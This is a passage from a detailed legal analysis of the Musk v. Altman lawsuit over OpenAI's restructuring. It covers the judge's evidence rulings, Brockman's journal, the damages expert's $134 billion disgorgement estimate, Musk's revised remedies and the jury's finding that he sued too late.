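- OpenAI's memorandum of understanding with the California attorney general, which itself stated that it had "no impact on any other case";
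- the Delaware attorney general's letter of non-objection.

Her main reason was that neither side had called a witness from either office. Jurors would have heard OpenAI's account of a negotiation outside court, and Musk's lawyers would have had nobody to cross-examine about it.

This deprived OpenAI of a good argument. Until 1964, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California, as the judge had explained in January when she held that Musk could sue as a donor. Jurors might reasonably want to know what the state's main enforcer of charity law thought of the deal. Still, a decision not to object in 2025 is weak evidence of the terms on which Musk gave money in 2016 and 2017. The compromise also protected Musk less than it seems to, because a juror who learns that OpenAI negotiated with two attorneys general and then restructured can guess how the negotiations ended.

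Musk objected to the WilmerHale evidence as hearsay and prejudicial. He also complained of selective disclosure, meaning sharing the helpful parts of lawyers' confidential work and withholding the rest. Gonzalez Rogers ruled that witnesses could say OpenAI consulted lawyers about the dismissal, which she thought "neither surprising nor controversial", but not that a prominent firm had conducted an independent investigation on which OpenAI relied. She reasoned that if OpenAI used the scope or nature of the investigation to bolster its position, Musk would have to be allowed to attack the investigation, leading to a mini-trial about it. She saw no basis for admitting the board resolutions, a press release about the results, two sets of emails on the media coverage or a social media post by Mira Murati.

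The judge had also refused to let Musk use the Wall Street Journal's account of the same events, so neither side could prove what happened in November 2023 through someone who had looked into it afterwards. OpenAI could still fairly complain that this was lopsided, because jurors later heard several former colleagues describe Altman as dishonest but never heard what the investigators concluded. Those colleagues, however, testified under oath, and OpenAI's lawyers could challenge them.

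### Sealing

Musk had largely failed to seal the filings about his politics and private life, but Gonzalez Rogers gave Microsoft more time. In Order No. 1 she told the parties to discuss the sealing of Microsoft's proprietary documents by 20 March and gave them considerations to guide the talks. The parties had still not agreed on how to treat competitively sensitive information when she issued Order No. 2, so she put off ruling on Microsoft's request to redact parts of the deposition of Musk's damages expert.

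The difference is easy to defend because a company can lose business if its rivals learn its contract terms, whereas Musk mainly stood to be embarrassed. The 3 p.m. rule also made the question urgent for Microsoft, because any contract the judge admitted would be public the same afternoon.

Some of its terms were already public, though. The January ruling disclosed that Microsoft's $1 billion investment of 2019 carried rights to up to $20 billion in profits. Microsoft could redeem up to $12 billion on the $2 billion it added in 2021, and up to $60 billion on the $10 billion it agreed to invest in 2023. The $60 billion cap grew by 20 percent a year from January 2025.

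### Musk's texts to Mark Zuckerberg

Within a week of Order No. 2, reporters were reading Musk's texts with Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, which also builds AI models. *2 years after Musk challenged Zuckerberg to a cage match* (Rogelberg, 2026) described an exchange of 3 February 2025 from newly unredacted filings. Zuckerberg wrote that DOGE, the federal cost-cutting body Musk was then leading, seemed to be making progress, and that Meta's teams were on alert to take down posts that threatened DOGE staff or exposed their personal details. Musk reacted with a heart and asked, "Are you open to the idea of bidding on the OpenAI IP" (intellectual property) with him and some others. Zuckerberg offered to discuss it "live", and Musk suggested calling the next day.

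Musk's lawyers had tried to keep such messages out of the trial. In another filing unsealed in late March, they called his communications with high-profile people "tangential and prejudicial" and accused the defendants of trying to exploit hostility toward Zuckerberg.

They had a point about the DOGE half of the exchange. The judge had allowed evidence about politics only if it concerned Musk's attempts to use political power against competitors such as OpenAI, and an offer to protect DOGE staff from harassment has nothing to do with that. The half about the bid is much more relevant. A week before making it, Musk invited the head of a competing AI developer to join him, which is hard to reconcile with a purely charitable motive.

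The texts do not show that Zuckerberg agreed. OpenAI itself had told the court that neither he nor Meta signed the letter of intent or took part in the bid, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Tried to Enlist Zuckerberg to Help Finance OpenAI Bid* (2025). The texts also do not show what Musk meant to do with the intellectual property, and they have no bearing on what Altman and Brockman told Musk in 2017. OpenAI's lawyers put the texts into evidence as DX 1156 on 30 April, the day they questioned Musk about the bid.

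### Brockman's journal

Musk's lawyers obtained Brockman's private files in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. The files, which Musk calls a diary, mix meeting notes with reflections, so fragments are easy to misread. Passages became public in January 2026 through Musk's filings and the judge's ruling. The day after that ruling, OpenAI published longer extracts with its own commentary in *The truth Elon left out* (2026).

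In September 2017, Brockman and Altman assured Musk that they favored the nonprofit. On 6 November, Brockman wrote that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp". He then wrote that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, since that would prove to be "a lie" if they converted soon afterwards. He predicted "a very nasty fight" and thought Musk's story would "correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end".

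Gonzalez Rogers cited the journal in January when she sent the case to trial, writing that it "could be read to suggest that Brockman intended to deceive". She was applying the summary judgment standard, which required her, unlike the jurors, to read the evidence in the light most favorable to Musk.

OpenAI's best reply is the sentence after the one about a lie, where Brockman wrote that their statement had to be that "right now we have these concerns" and that they wanted to look at the fundraising landscape. In context, he seems to have been working out what he could honestly tell Musk. OpenAI also says that "committed" had a particular meaning at the time. According to the company, Zilis had said that Musk wanted Brockman and Sutskever to commit by giving him two more board seats, promising not to quit for a while and signing an agreement not to solicit staff. They never accepted these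 terms.

A well-known line about stealing the nonprofit also has a different meaning when quoted in full. Brockman wrote that "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him", meaning to convert it without Musk, and that doing so would be "pretty morally bankrupt". On its face this is a reason not to convert, but it hurts OpenAI because the company later created a for-profit without Musk, and the entry shows that Brockman had recognized the moral objection.

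The longer extracts hurt Musk most where they record his own words. His filing quoted him as insisting that OpenAI remain "essentially [a] philanthropic endeavor". According to the notes of that September 2017 call, he was asking how to "transition from non-profit to something" that would be essentially philanthropic and "B-corp or C-corp or something", and he added that the nonprofit should still exist in some form. This is strong evidence that he did not object to a for-profit as such, but it does not show that he would have accepted one that he was not part of and that took over nearly all the nonprofit's staff and intellectual property.

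OpenAI's explanation is incomplete. Its extract also omits text, marked by an ellipsis, right after the line about not having been honest. Its post did not address an entry from a few days later, headed "our plan", in which Brockman wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions" and that maybe they should "flip to a for profit". As late as January 2018, he was telling Musk that OpenAI would try its best to remain a nonprofit. That assurance is more useful to Musk than the September ones because it came after the entries about wanting a b-corp. But it was not a promise, and OpenAI says Musk agreed that same month to raise $10 billion by selling a new cryptocurrency, which would have involved a for-profit subsidiary.

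The journal is also weaker evidence against Altman than against Brockman. In the notes of 6 November, Altman says he would like Musk "to stay on board, not go to war", and that he mostly wants his two colleagues to be happy and motivated. If anything, this makes him seem less eager than Brockman to get rid of Musk.

At trial, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo made the most effective use of a line Brockman had written: "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Gonzalez Rogers dated it to September 2017, while Local News Matters placed it in August. Brockman testified that a billion dollars would have made the "blood, sweat and tears" worthwhile. Molo noted that Brockman's stake was now worth close to $30 billion and asked whether he had given back the other $29 billion. Brockman eventually conceded that he had not.

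The exchange was effective, and it shows that Brockman was thinking about getting rich while he ran a charity, but it is poor evidence of a plot against Musk. The founders were then discussing a for-profit company in which Musk would have held a bare majority and Brockman and Sutskever 11 percent each, so Brockman had an obvious reason to wonder what his share might be worth. Bloomberg's *Brockman says Musk vowed on trial's eve to make him 'hated'* reported that OpenAI's lawyers complained Musk's side had "staged" the snippets "for maximum misrepresentation", with dates and context missing. The longer text supports that complaint for several passages, but by no means all.

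### The settlement messages

OpenAI also tried to use a much more recent document, Musk's 25 April message to Brockman about "the most hated men in America". Musk had written first to gauge interest in a settlement, and Brockman had proposed that each side drop its claims, which Local News Matters called a "walkaway". Musk's reply ended "If you insist, so it will be", according to the OpenAI filing quoted in Reuters' *Musk sought settlement with OpenAI before Oakland trial, filing shows* (2026).

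Brockman's proposal of a walkaway is a little surprising. Gold reports in *Musk wanted to settle with OpenAI just days before their courtroom showdown* that Altman had worried on a podcast in April that Musk would drop the case just before trial and leave OpenAI with no chance to tell its side. A walkaway would also have denied OpenAI that chance, but it would have removed the risk of losing.

Order No. 1 barred evidence of settlement discussions, so OpenAI needed grounds for introducing the message. Its lawyers called it "menacing" and a "threat", and argued that it "tends to prove motive and bias" because it showed Musk was suing to attack a competitor and its leaders. *Musk Seemingly Tried to Strong-Arm a Settlement Out of OpenAI Before Trial* reported that they wanted Brockman to describe the exchange on the stand and did not intend to introduce a screenshot.

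The argument had some basis in law. Rule 408, the federal rule on settlement talks, forbids using them to prove or disprove a disputed claim, but it lets a judge admit them for another purpose, such as showing that a witness is biased. Musk's reply is decent evidence that he was hostile and willing to use bad publicity as leverage. It is much weaker evidence that he was suing to help xAI, since someone who sincerely believed that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity could have sent the same reply.

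Gonzalez Rogers rejected the request on Monday 4 May, before the jury came in, because Musk had already finished testifying. She said OpenAI should have raised the message with him directly and could not now bring it in "by the backdoor" through Brockman. If the lawyers wanted to question Musk's motives, she told them, "that was the time to do it." Brockman had received the message before Musk took the stand, so OpenAI could have asked her permission then. Because it waited, she did not have to decide whether a threat made during settlement talks falls under the bar.

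## The damages evidence and the change in what Musk asked for

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million, and in January 2026 he asked the court for up to $134 billion. He could ask for so much because he sought disgorgement. Compensatory damages repay a victim's loss, and Musk would have struggled to show a loss far above what he had donated. Disgorgement makes a wrongdoer give up the profit attributable to the wrong, however little the victim lost, so that nobody profits from breaking a duty. Musk's lawyers had to prove how much OpenAI and Microsoft had gained and how much of that gain came from Musk.

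Musk's side had one damages witness, C. Paul Wazzan, an economist at the consulting firm Berkeley Research Group and a venture capitalist. At the pretrial conference on 13 March, Gonzalez Rogers said that if she excluded him, "this trial is done, because they have no evidence of damages, right?", according to PYMNTS's *Musk’s $134 Billion Claim in OpenAI Case Questioned by Judge*.

### How Wazzan reached $134 billion

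To reach his figure for OpenAI, Wazzan multiplied the current value of the for-profit business by the nonprofit's share of it and by the portion of the nonprofit's value that he attributed to Musk, as OpenAI (2026) explained in a court filing of 10 April. He valued the business at $500 billion, which was OpenAI's valuation in the fall of 2025, according to Drew in *What OpenAI Could Owe Elon Musk; An xAI Hiring Spree*. He put the nonprofit's share at a little over a quarter. Most of the argument was about the portion attributed to Musk, which he put at 50 to 75 percent.

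Wazzan derived the percentage from four inputs, which the judge listed in Order No. 2:

1. Musk's share of the money that OpenAI received before he left in 2018;
2. the stake proposed for Musk in a 2017 "cap table", a draft list of who would own how much of a for-profit company;
3. Musk's current stake in xAI;
4. Musk's non-monetary help, such as technical guidance and business advice.

The first input is the most solid, although a large share of the early money is not the same as a large share of what the company later became. The second and third concern what Musk would own as a founder with shares, but he never received shares in OpenAI, the company in the 2017 table never existed, and xAI is a different business. The fourth is real but hard to measure, and OpenAI complained that Wazzan had not quantified it.

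Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *The Trial of the Century* (2026) reported the resulting ranges from the notice of remedies that Musk filed on 16 January:

| Wrongful gains | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $65.50 billion | $109.43 billion |
| Microsoft | $13.30 billion | $25.06 billion |
| Total | $78.80 billion | $134.49 billion |

If the nonprofit owned 26.2 percent of a $500 billion business, its stake was worth $131 billion, and half of that is $65.5 billion, the low figure for OpenAI. Seventy-five percent of the same stake is only about $98 billion. For 75 percent to equal the high figure of $109.43 billion, the stake would have to be worth about $146 billion, so Wazzan must have varied the valuation or the nonprofit's share as well as the percentage.

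In Order No. 2 the judge described the 50 to 75 percent as a share of OpenAI's value, but Wazzan applied it only to what the nonprofit owned. He therefore credited Musk with roughly 13 to 22 percent of the whole business. That is still a large share for $38 million and advice, but it is less absurd than 50 to 75 percent would be.

Wazzan applied the same percentages to Microsoft. Working backward from his totals gives a starting figure of about $27 billion to $33 billion in gains. Microsoft received a 27 percent stake when OpenAI restructured, according to PYMNTS. At a $500 billion valuation, that stake would be worth $135 billion, so he evidently did not treat all of it as a wrongful gain.

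The defendants said Musk was asking for 2,900 times what he had donated, Bloomberg Government reported. That matches the top of the range for OpenAI alone, since $109.43 billion divided by $38 million is about 2,880. Using the full $134 billion would give about 3,500. The ratio is a weak argument against the claim, because someone who backs a very successful company at the start can make an enormous multiple. The better objection is that Musk was a donor. Wazzan conceded in his deposition that he had no reason to think Musk "expected a financial return", according to Briefly's *Elon Musk accused of making up math to squeeze $134B from OpenAI*.

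### The attempt to exclude Wazzan

The defendants filed a Daubert motion on 16 January against Wazzan's third through sixth opinions. The third was the 50 to 75 percent estimate, and the other three used it to calculate the gains. Microsoft separately challenged his figures for its gains in its third motion in limine. Nobody disputed that he was qualified. Gonzalez Rogers denied both motions in Order No. 2.

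The broadest complaint was that Wazzan had invented his method. The judge replied that valuing Silicon Valley startups involves unusual factors, that the facts of the case were relatively novel, and that experts in uncertain fields often have to come up with new hypotheses. She added that he cited financial literature and had experience funding startups. Her reasoning is only partly convincing. Startup investors do judge early contributions loosely, but they agree on a stake before anyone knows what the company will be worth. Wazzan chose Musk's percentage after OpenAI had reached a valuation of $500 billion.

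The defendants also accused him of picking convenient inputs. She declined to exclude his testimony on that ground because whoever decides the facts should judge how much weight it deserves.

They also said he had ignored everyone except Musk. "I don't need to know all the other people," he had testified, as Briefly quoted him, and OpenAI argued that he had in effect credited its other founders, its investors and the scientists behind ChatGPT with "zero percent of the nonprofit's current value". The judge wrote that the record contradicted this criticism and cited four paragraphs of his report. The two positions may conflict less than they seem to, because a share of early funding compares Musk with other donors but doesn't account for the people who built the product.

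Wazzan did not divide his figure between claims, which was a more practical problem. Four claims were then headed for trial, and Musk had donated over several years. If jurors had decided that only the assurances of late 2017 deceived him, they might have wanted to count only the money he gave afterwards, and Wazzan had no figure for that. Gonzalez Rogers answered that a damages expert may assume liability and leave other witnesses to prove what caused the gains. Musk wanted the same remedy for every claim, and jurors could accept part of an expert's testimony. That is sound law, but jurors who wanted to reduce Wazzan's figure would have had no way to work out by how much.

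Microsoft argued that Wazzan had not separated the gains from its own misconduct from the gains from OpenAI's. The judge agreed with Musk that Wazzan did not have to, because someone who aids and abets a wrong is liable for the wrong itself, even if another party carried out most of it. She relied on *American Master Lease v. Idanta Partners*, a 2014 California case in which the defendants had bought stock in a company whose founders were violating their duties to the plaintiff. That court allowed disgorgement of the profit on the stock. Jurors would still have had to decide which of Microsoft's investments, if any, had contributed to the harm.

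The last objection was double counting. Wazzan assumed that Microsoft's stake in the for-profit should flow back to the nonprofit, so an award based on the nonprofit's holdings and another based on Microsoft's could cover some of the same value. Gonzalez Rogers put the issue off until after the trial. She wrote that Musk could not recover the same money twice and that the two calculations merely gave "options for recovery".

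She was nonetheless skeptical of the figures. At the March hearing she called Wazzan's report "not particularly persuasive", Bloomberg Government reported. She predicted that jurors would see he was "pulling these numbers out of the air", according to The Information, as quoted in Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says He Won't Profit From OpenAI Lawsuit*. Under Rule 702, however, she had to decide whether his method was reliable enough for jurors to weigh. Unlike the extinction probabilities that Stuart Russell had borrowed, Wazzan's percentages were his own, and he had explained where they came from, so the defendants could challenge them in cross-examination.

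### Punitive damages and the advisory jury

The Daily Journal's *Musk can't seek punitive damages in OpenAI fraud case, judge rules* (2026) reports that on 31 March, Gonzalez Rogers ruled that the restitution Musk wanted was equitable, not legal, and that he could not seek punitive damages. As a result, the jury would no longer decide the money. Restitution means giving up a gain, and disgorgement is one form of it.

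In federal court, parties generally have a right to a jury when they seek a legal remedy, such as compensation for a loss, but the judge decides on equitable remedies, such as injunctions. Musk's lawyers had argued that his claim was legal because he was "recovering money to pay for some benefit the defendant had received from him", in the words of the pretrial statement that OpenAI quoted.

Musk could not receive punitive damages because they depend on an award of compensatory damages, which he was not seeking, as Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Elon Musk drops fraud claims v. Sam Altman, OpenAI* explained. The ruling also removed the only situation in which Order No. 1 would have let jurors hear about a party's general wealth.

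Order No. 1 had declined to divide the trial. At the conference three days earlier, the judge had still expected jurors to propose an amount of damages, though probably only as advice to her. When the jurors were seated on 27 April, their findings on liability were also advisory. Local News Matters reported that by the closing arguments in May, the judge had split the case into two phases, and jurors had no part in the second. AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al* describes the result as a bench trial, decided by the judge, with an advisory jury.

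The ruling of 31 March probably explains most of this change. Once the money was an equitable matter, the fraud claims were the clearest remaining reason for a binding jury verdict, and Musk dropped those before the trial began. The change hurt Wazzan's evidence. The judge had found it unconvincing but admitted it, partly because jurors could assess it for themselves, and now he had to persuade only her.

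### Musk renounces the money

In March, Musk wrote on X that he would donate any winnings to charity. On 7 April Musk (2026), in *Plaintiff’s Amended Notice of Remedies*, told the court that he would not seek any remedy for his own benefit. If he won, he would ask the judge for five orders:

1. a permanent injunction holding OpenAI to its founding commitments on safety, open research and broad public benefit, with the court able to police future products, fundraising and deals that affected them;
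2. the removal of Altman from the nonprofit's board, and of Altman and Brockman as officers of the for-profit;
3. the transfer to the charity of the equity and other personal benefits that the two men had gained from the for-profit business;
4. the return to the charity of all other wrongful gains, including Microsoft's;
5. the unwinding of the for-profit conversion, which he called the most fundamental of the five.

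The new plan fixed a serious weakness in the old one. Musk was accusing OpenAI of looting a charity, but the January plan would have made the charity, itself a defendant, pay him. Jurors would have needed persuading that this protected the charity, especially since Wazzan had accepted in his deposition that some of the nonprofit's interests "would transfer to Musk".

OpenAI responded on 10 April that Musk was staging a "legal ambush" less than three weeks before trial. It said he had pursued a single remedy for months and had refused to specify any others when its lawyers asked. On 13 March the judge had asked Musk's counsel whether he wanted the same remedy on all four claims, and counsel had said, "Correct, Your Honor." She then said that he was not seeking any other kind, and counsel did not disagree.

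This complaint is partly overstated, because Musk had told the court in January that he planned to seek "appropriate equitable relief", including an injunction, after a favorable verdict. OpenAI dismissed the passage as boilerplate. It was vague, but it gave OpenAI notice that he planned to seek an injunction.

OpenAI had a stronger argument about the evidence rulings. Musk had asked the judge to exclude the attorneys general's decisions on the October 2025 restructuring, and Molo had argued that the officials' role had "nothing to do with the issues in the case". She granted most of that motion. Two weeks later Musk made undoing the same restructuring his main goal, and it would be odd to consider that without looking at what two states' charity regulators had decided about it. His own nonprofit expert, David Schizer, had also testified that he was concerned with earlier restructurings and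 "not this [2025] transaction itself". Since the judge alone would decide on remedies, she could have looked at the excluded documents in the second phase, so the harm to OpenAI was probably smaller than it claimed.

OpenAI raised two further legal objections. First, it argued that a claim for money on behalf of the nonprofit is derivative, meaning that it belongs to the organization, and the judge had ruled in May 2025 that Musk had no standing to bring such claims. Second, it said that California law lets only a director, a sufficient number of members or the attorney general sue to remove a charity's director, and that Musk was none of these. Musk relied on a different provision, which allows a plaintiff with standing to "enjoin, correct, obtain damages for or to otherwise remedy" a breach of charitable trust. OpenAI pointed out that the attorney general had brought both of the cases he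 cited for removing directors.

The change also undermined Wazzan's calculation. When asked at his deposition what portion of the OpenAI gains he had calculated was a gain by the nonprofit, he answered, "All of it." Ordering a charity to return its own holdings to itself would make no sense, so only Microsoft's $13 billion to $25 billion of the $134 billion could clearly have been transferred. Wazzan had not calculated any wrongful profits for Altman, Brockman or any OpenAI company other than the nonprofit. Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reported in mid-May that Musk was still seeking up to $134 billion, now for the nonprofit.

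Gonzalez Rogers wrote that she had "significant reservations" about Musk's pledge and ordered him to file a sworn waiver by Monday 20 April covering himself, xAI and any fund he controlled, according to MLex's *Musk ordered by US judge to file pledge to not benefit* (2026). Including funds mattered because a donor can give money to charity and still direct where it goes.

Musk answered that he would claim nothing for himself, his AI company or his funds, according to MLex's *Musk pledges no direct financial benefit in US OpenAI case* (2026). He preferred that an award go directly to the OpenAI charity and irrevocably committed to that "if it is available". The condition was sensible because OpenAI's argument about standing was unresolved. Musk still had a competing interest after the waiver, because removing OpenAI's leaders and unwinding its corporate structure could have helped xAI more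 than a payment would have.

In the same filings, Musk agreed to drop the fraud and constructive fraud claims. The judge granted his request on Friday 24 April, three days before jury selection (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026, *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*). Musk said he wanted to "streamline the case" and focus on the claims closest to his goal of holding OpenAI to its charitable mission, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World. He had little reason to keep the fraud claims, because they required proof of intent and, without punitive damages, no longer offered him anything beyond the charitable trust claim. His lawyers could still use Brockman's journal to attack the defendants' honesty.

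### The verdict and the appeal

The jurors began deliberating on Monday 18 May, after eleven days of live testimony from more than twenty witnesses. Meanwhile, the judge started the second phase, on remedies. In less than two hours, the jury returned a unanimous finding that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted it at once. The remedies phase would not continue, according to Piedmont Exedra's *The jury leaves us hanging*. Neither the jury nor the judge decided what OpenAI or Microsoft had gained, so nobody accepted or rejected Wazzan's figures, and the double-counting issue that the judge had put off until after the trial no longer mattered.

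Jurors answered only the questions about timing, as the verdict form published by The Decoder (2026) shows. The American Bazaar (2026) reported that OpenAI had argued the alleged harm occurred before 5 August 2021 for the first claim, 5 August 2022 for the second and 14 November 2021 for the third. The first two dates are three and two years before Musk sued, which fits the limitation periods for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. The claim that Microsoft aided the breach also failed, because it depended on the breach claim.

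Gonzalez Rogers said that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding and that she had been ready to dismiss the case on the spot, Michigan Public (2026) reported. In January she had thought the evidence on timing conflicted enough to need a jury. These positions are compatible, because a judge can think reasonable jurors might go either way and still find one side's evidence much stronger after hearing it all.

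Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. He complained that he had lost on "a calendar technicality", as quoted in Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, and that the judge had used the jury as a "fig leaf", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). These complaints were about the deadline and the jury's role, not the evidence she had excluded. An appeal normally has to wait until the whole case is finished, so Molo planned to ask the judge's permission to appeal before the claims and counterclaims she had set aside were resolved.

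She suggested that Musk would have difficulty on appeal, Fortune (2026) reported. Appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact, and when Musk should have discovered the alleged wrong is largely a question of fact. The advisory jury's verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court, Northwestern University law professor Shari Diamond said in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026). The Ninth Circuit would therefore review the judge's decision that Musk sued too late, though the jury's unanimity makes that decision look more legitimate to everyone else.
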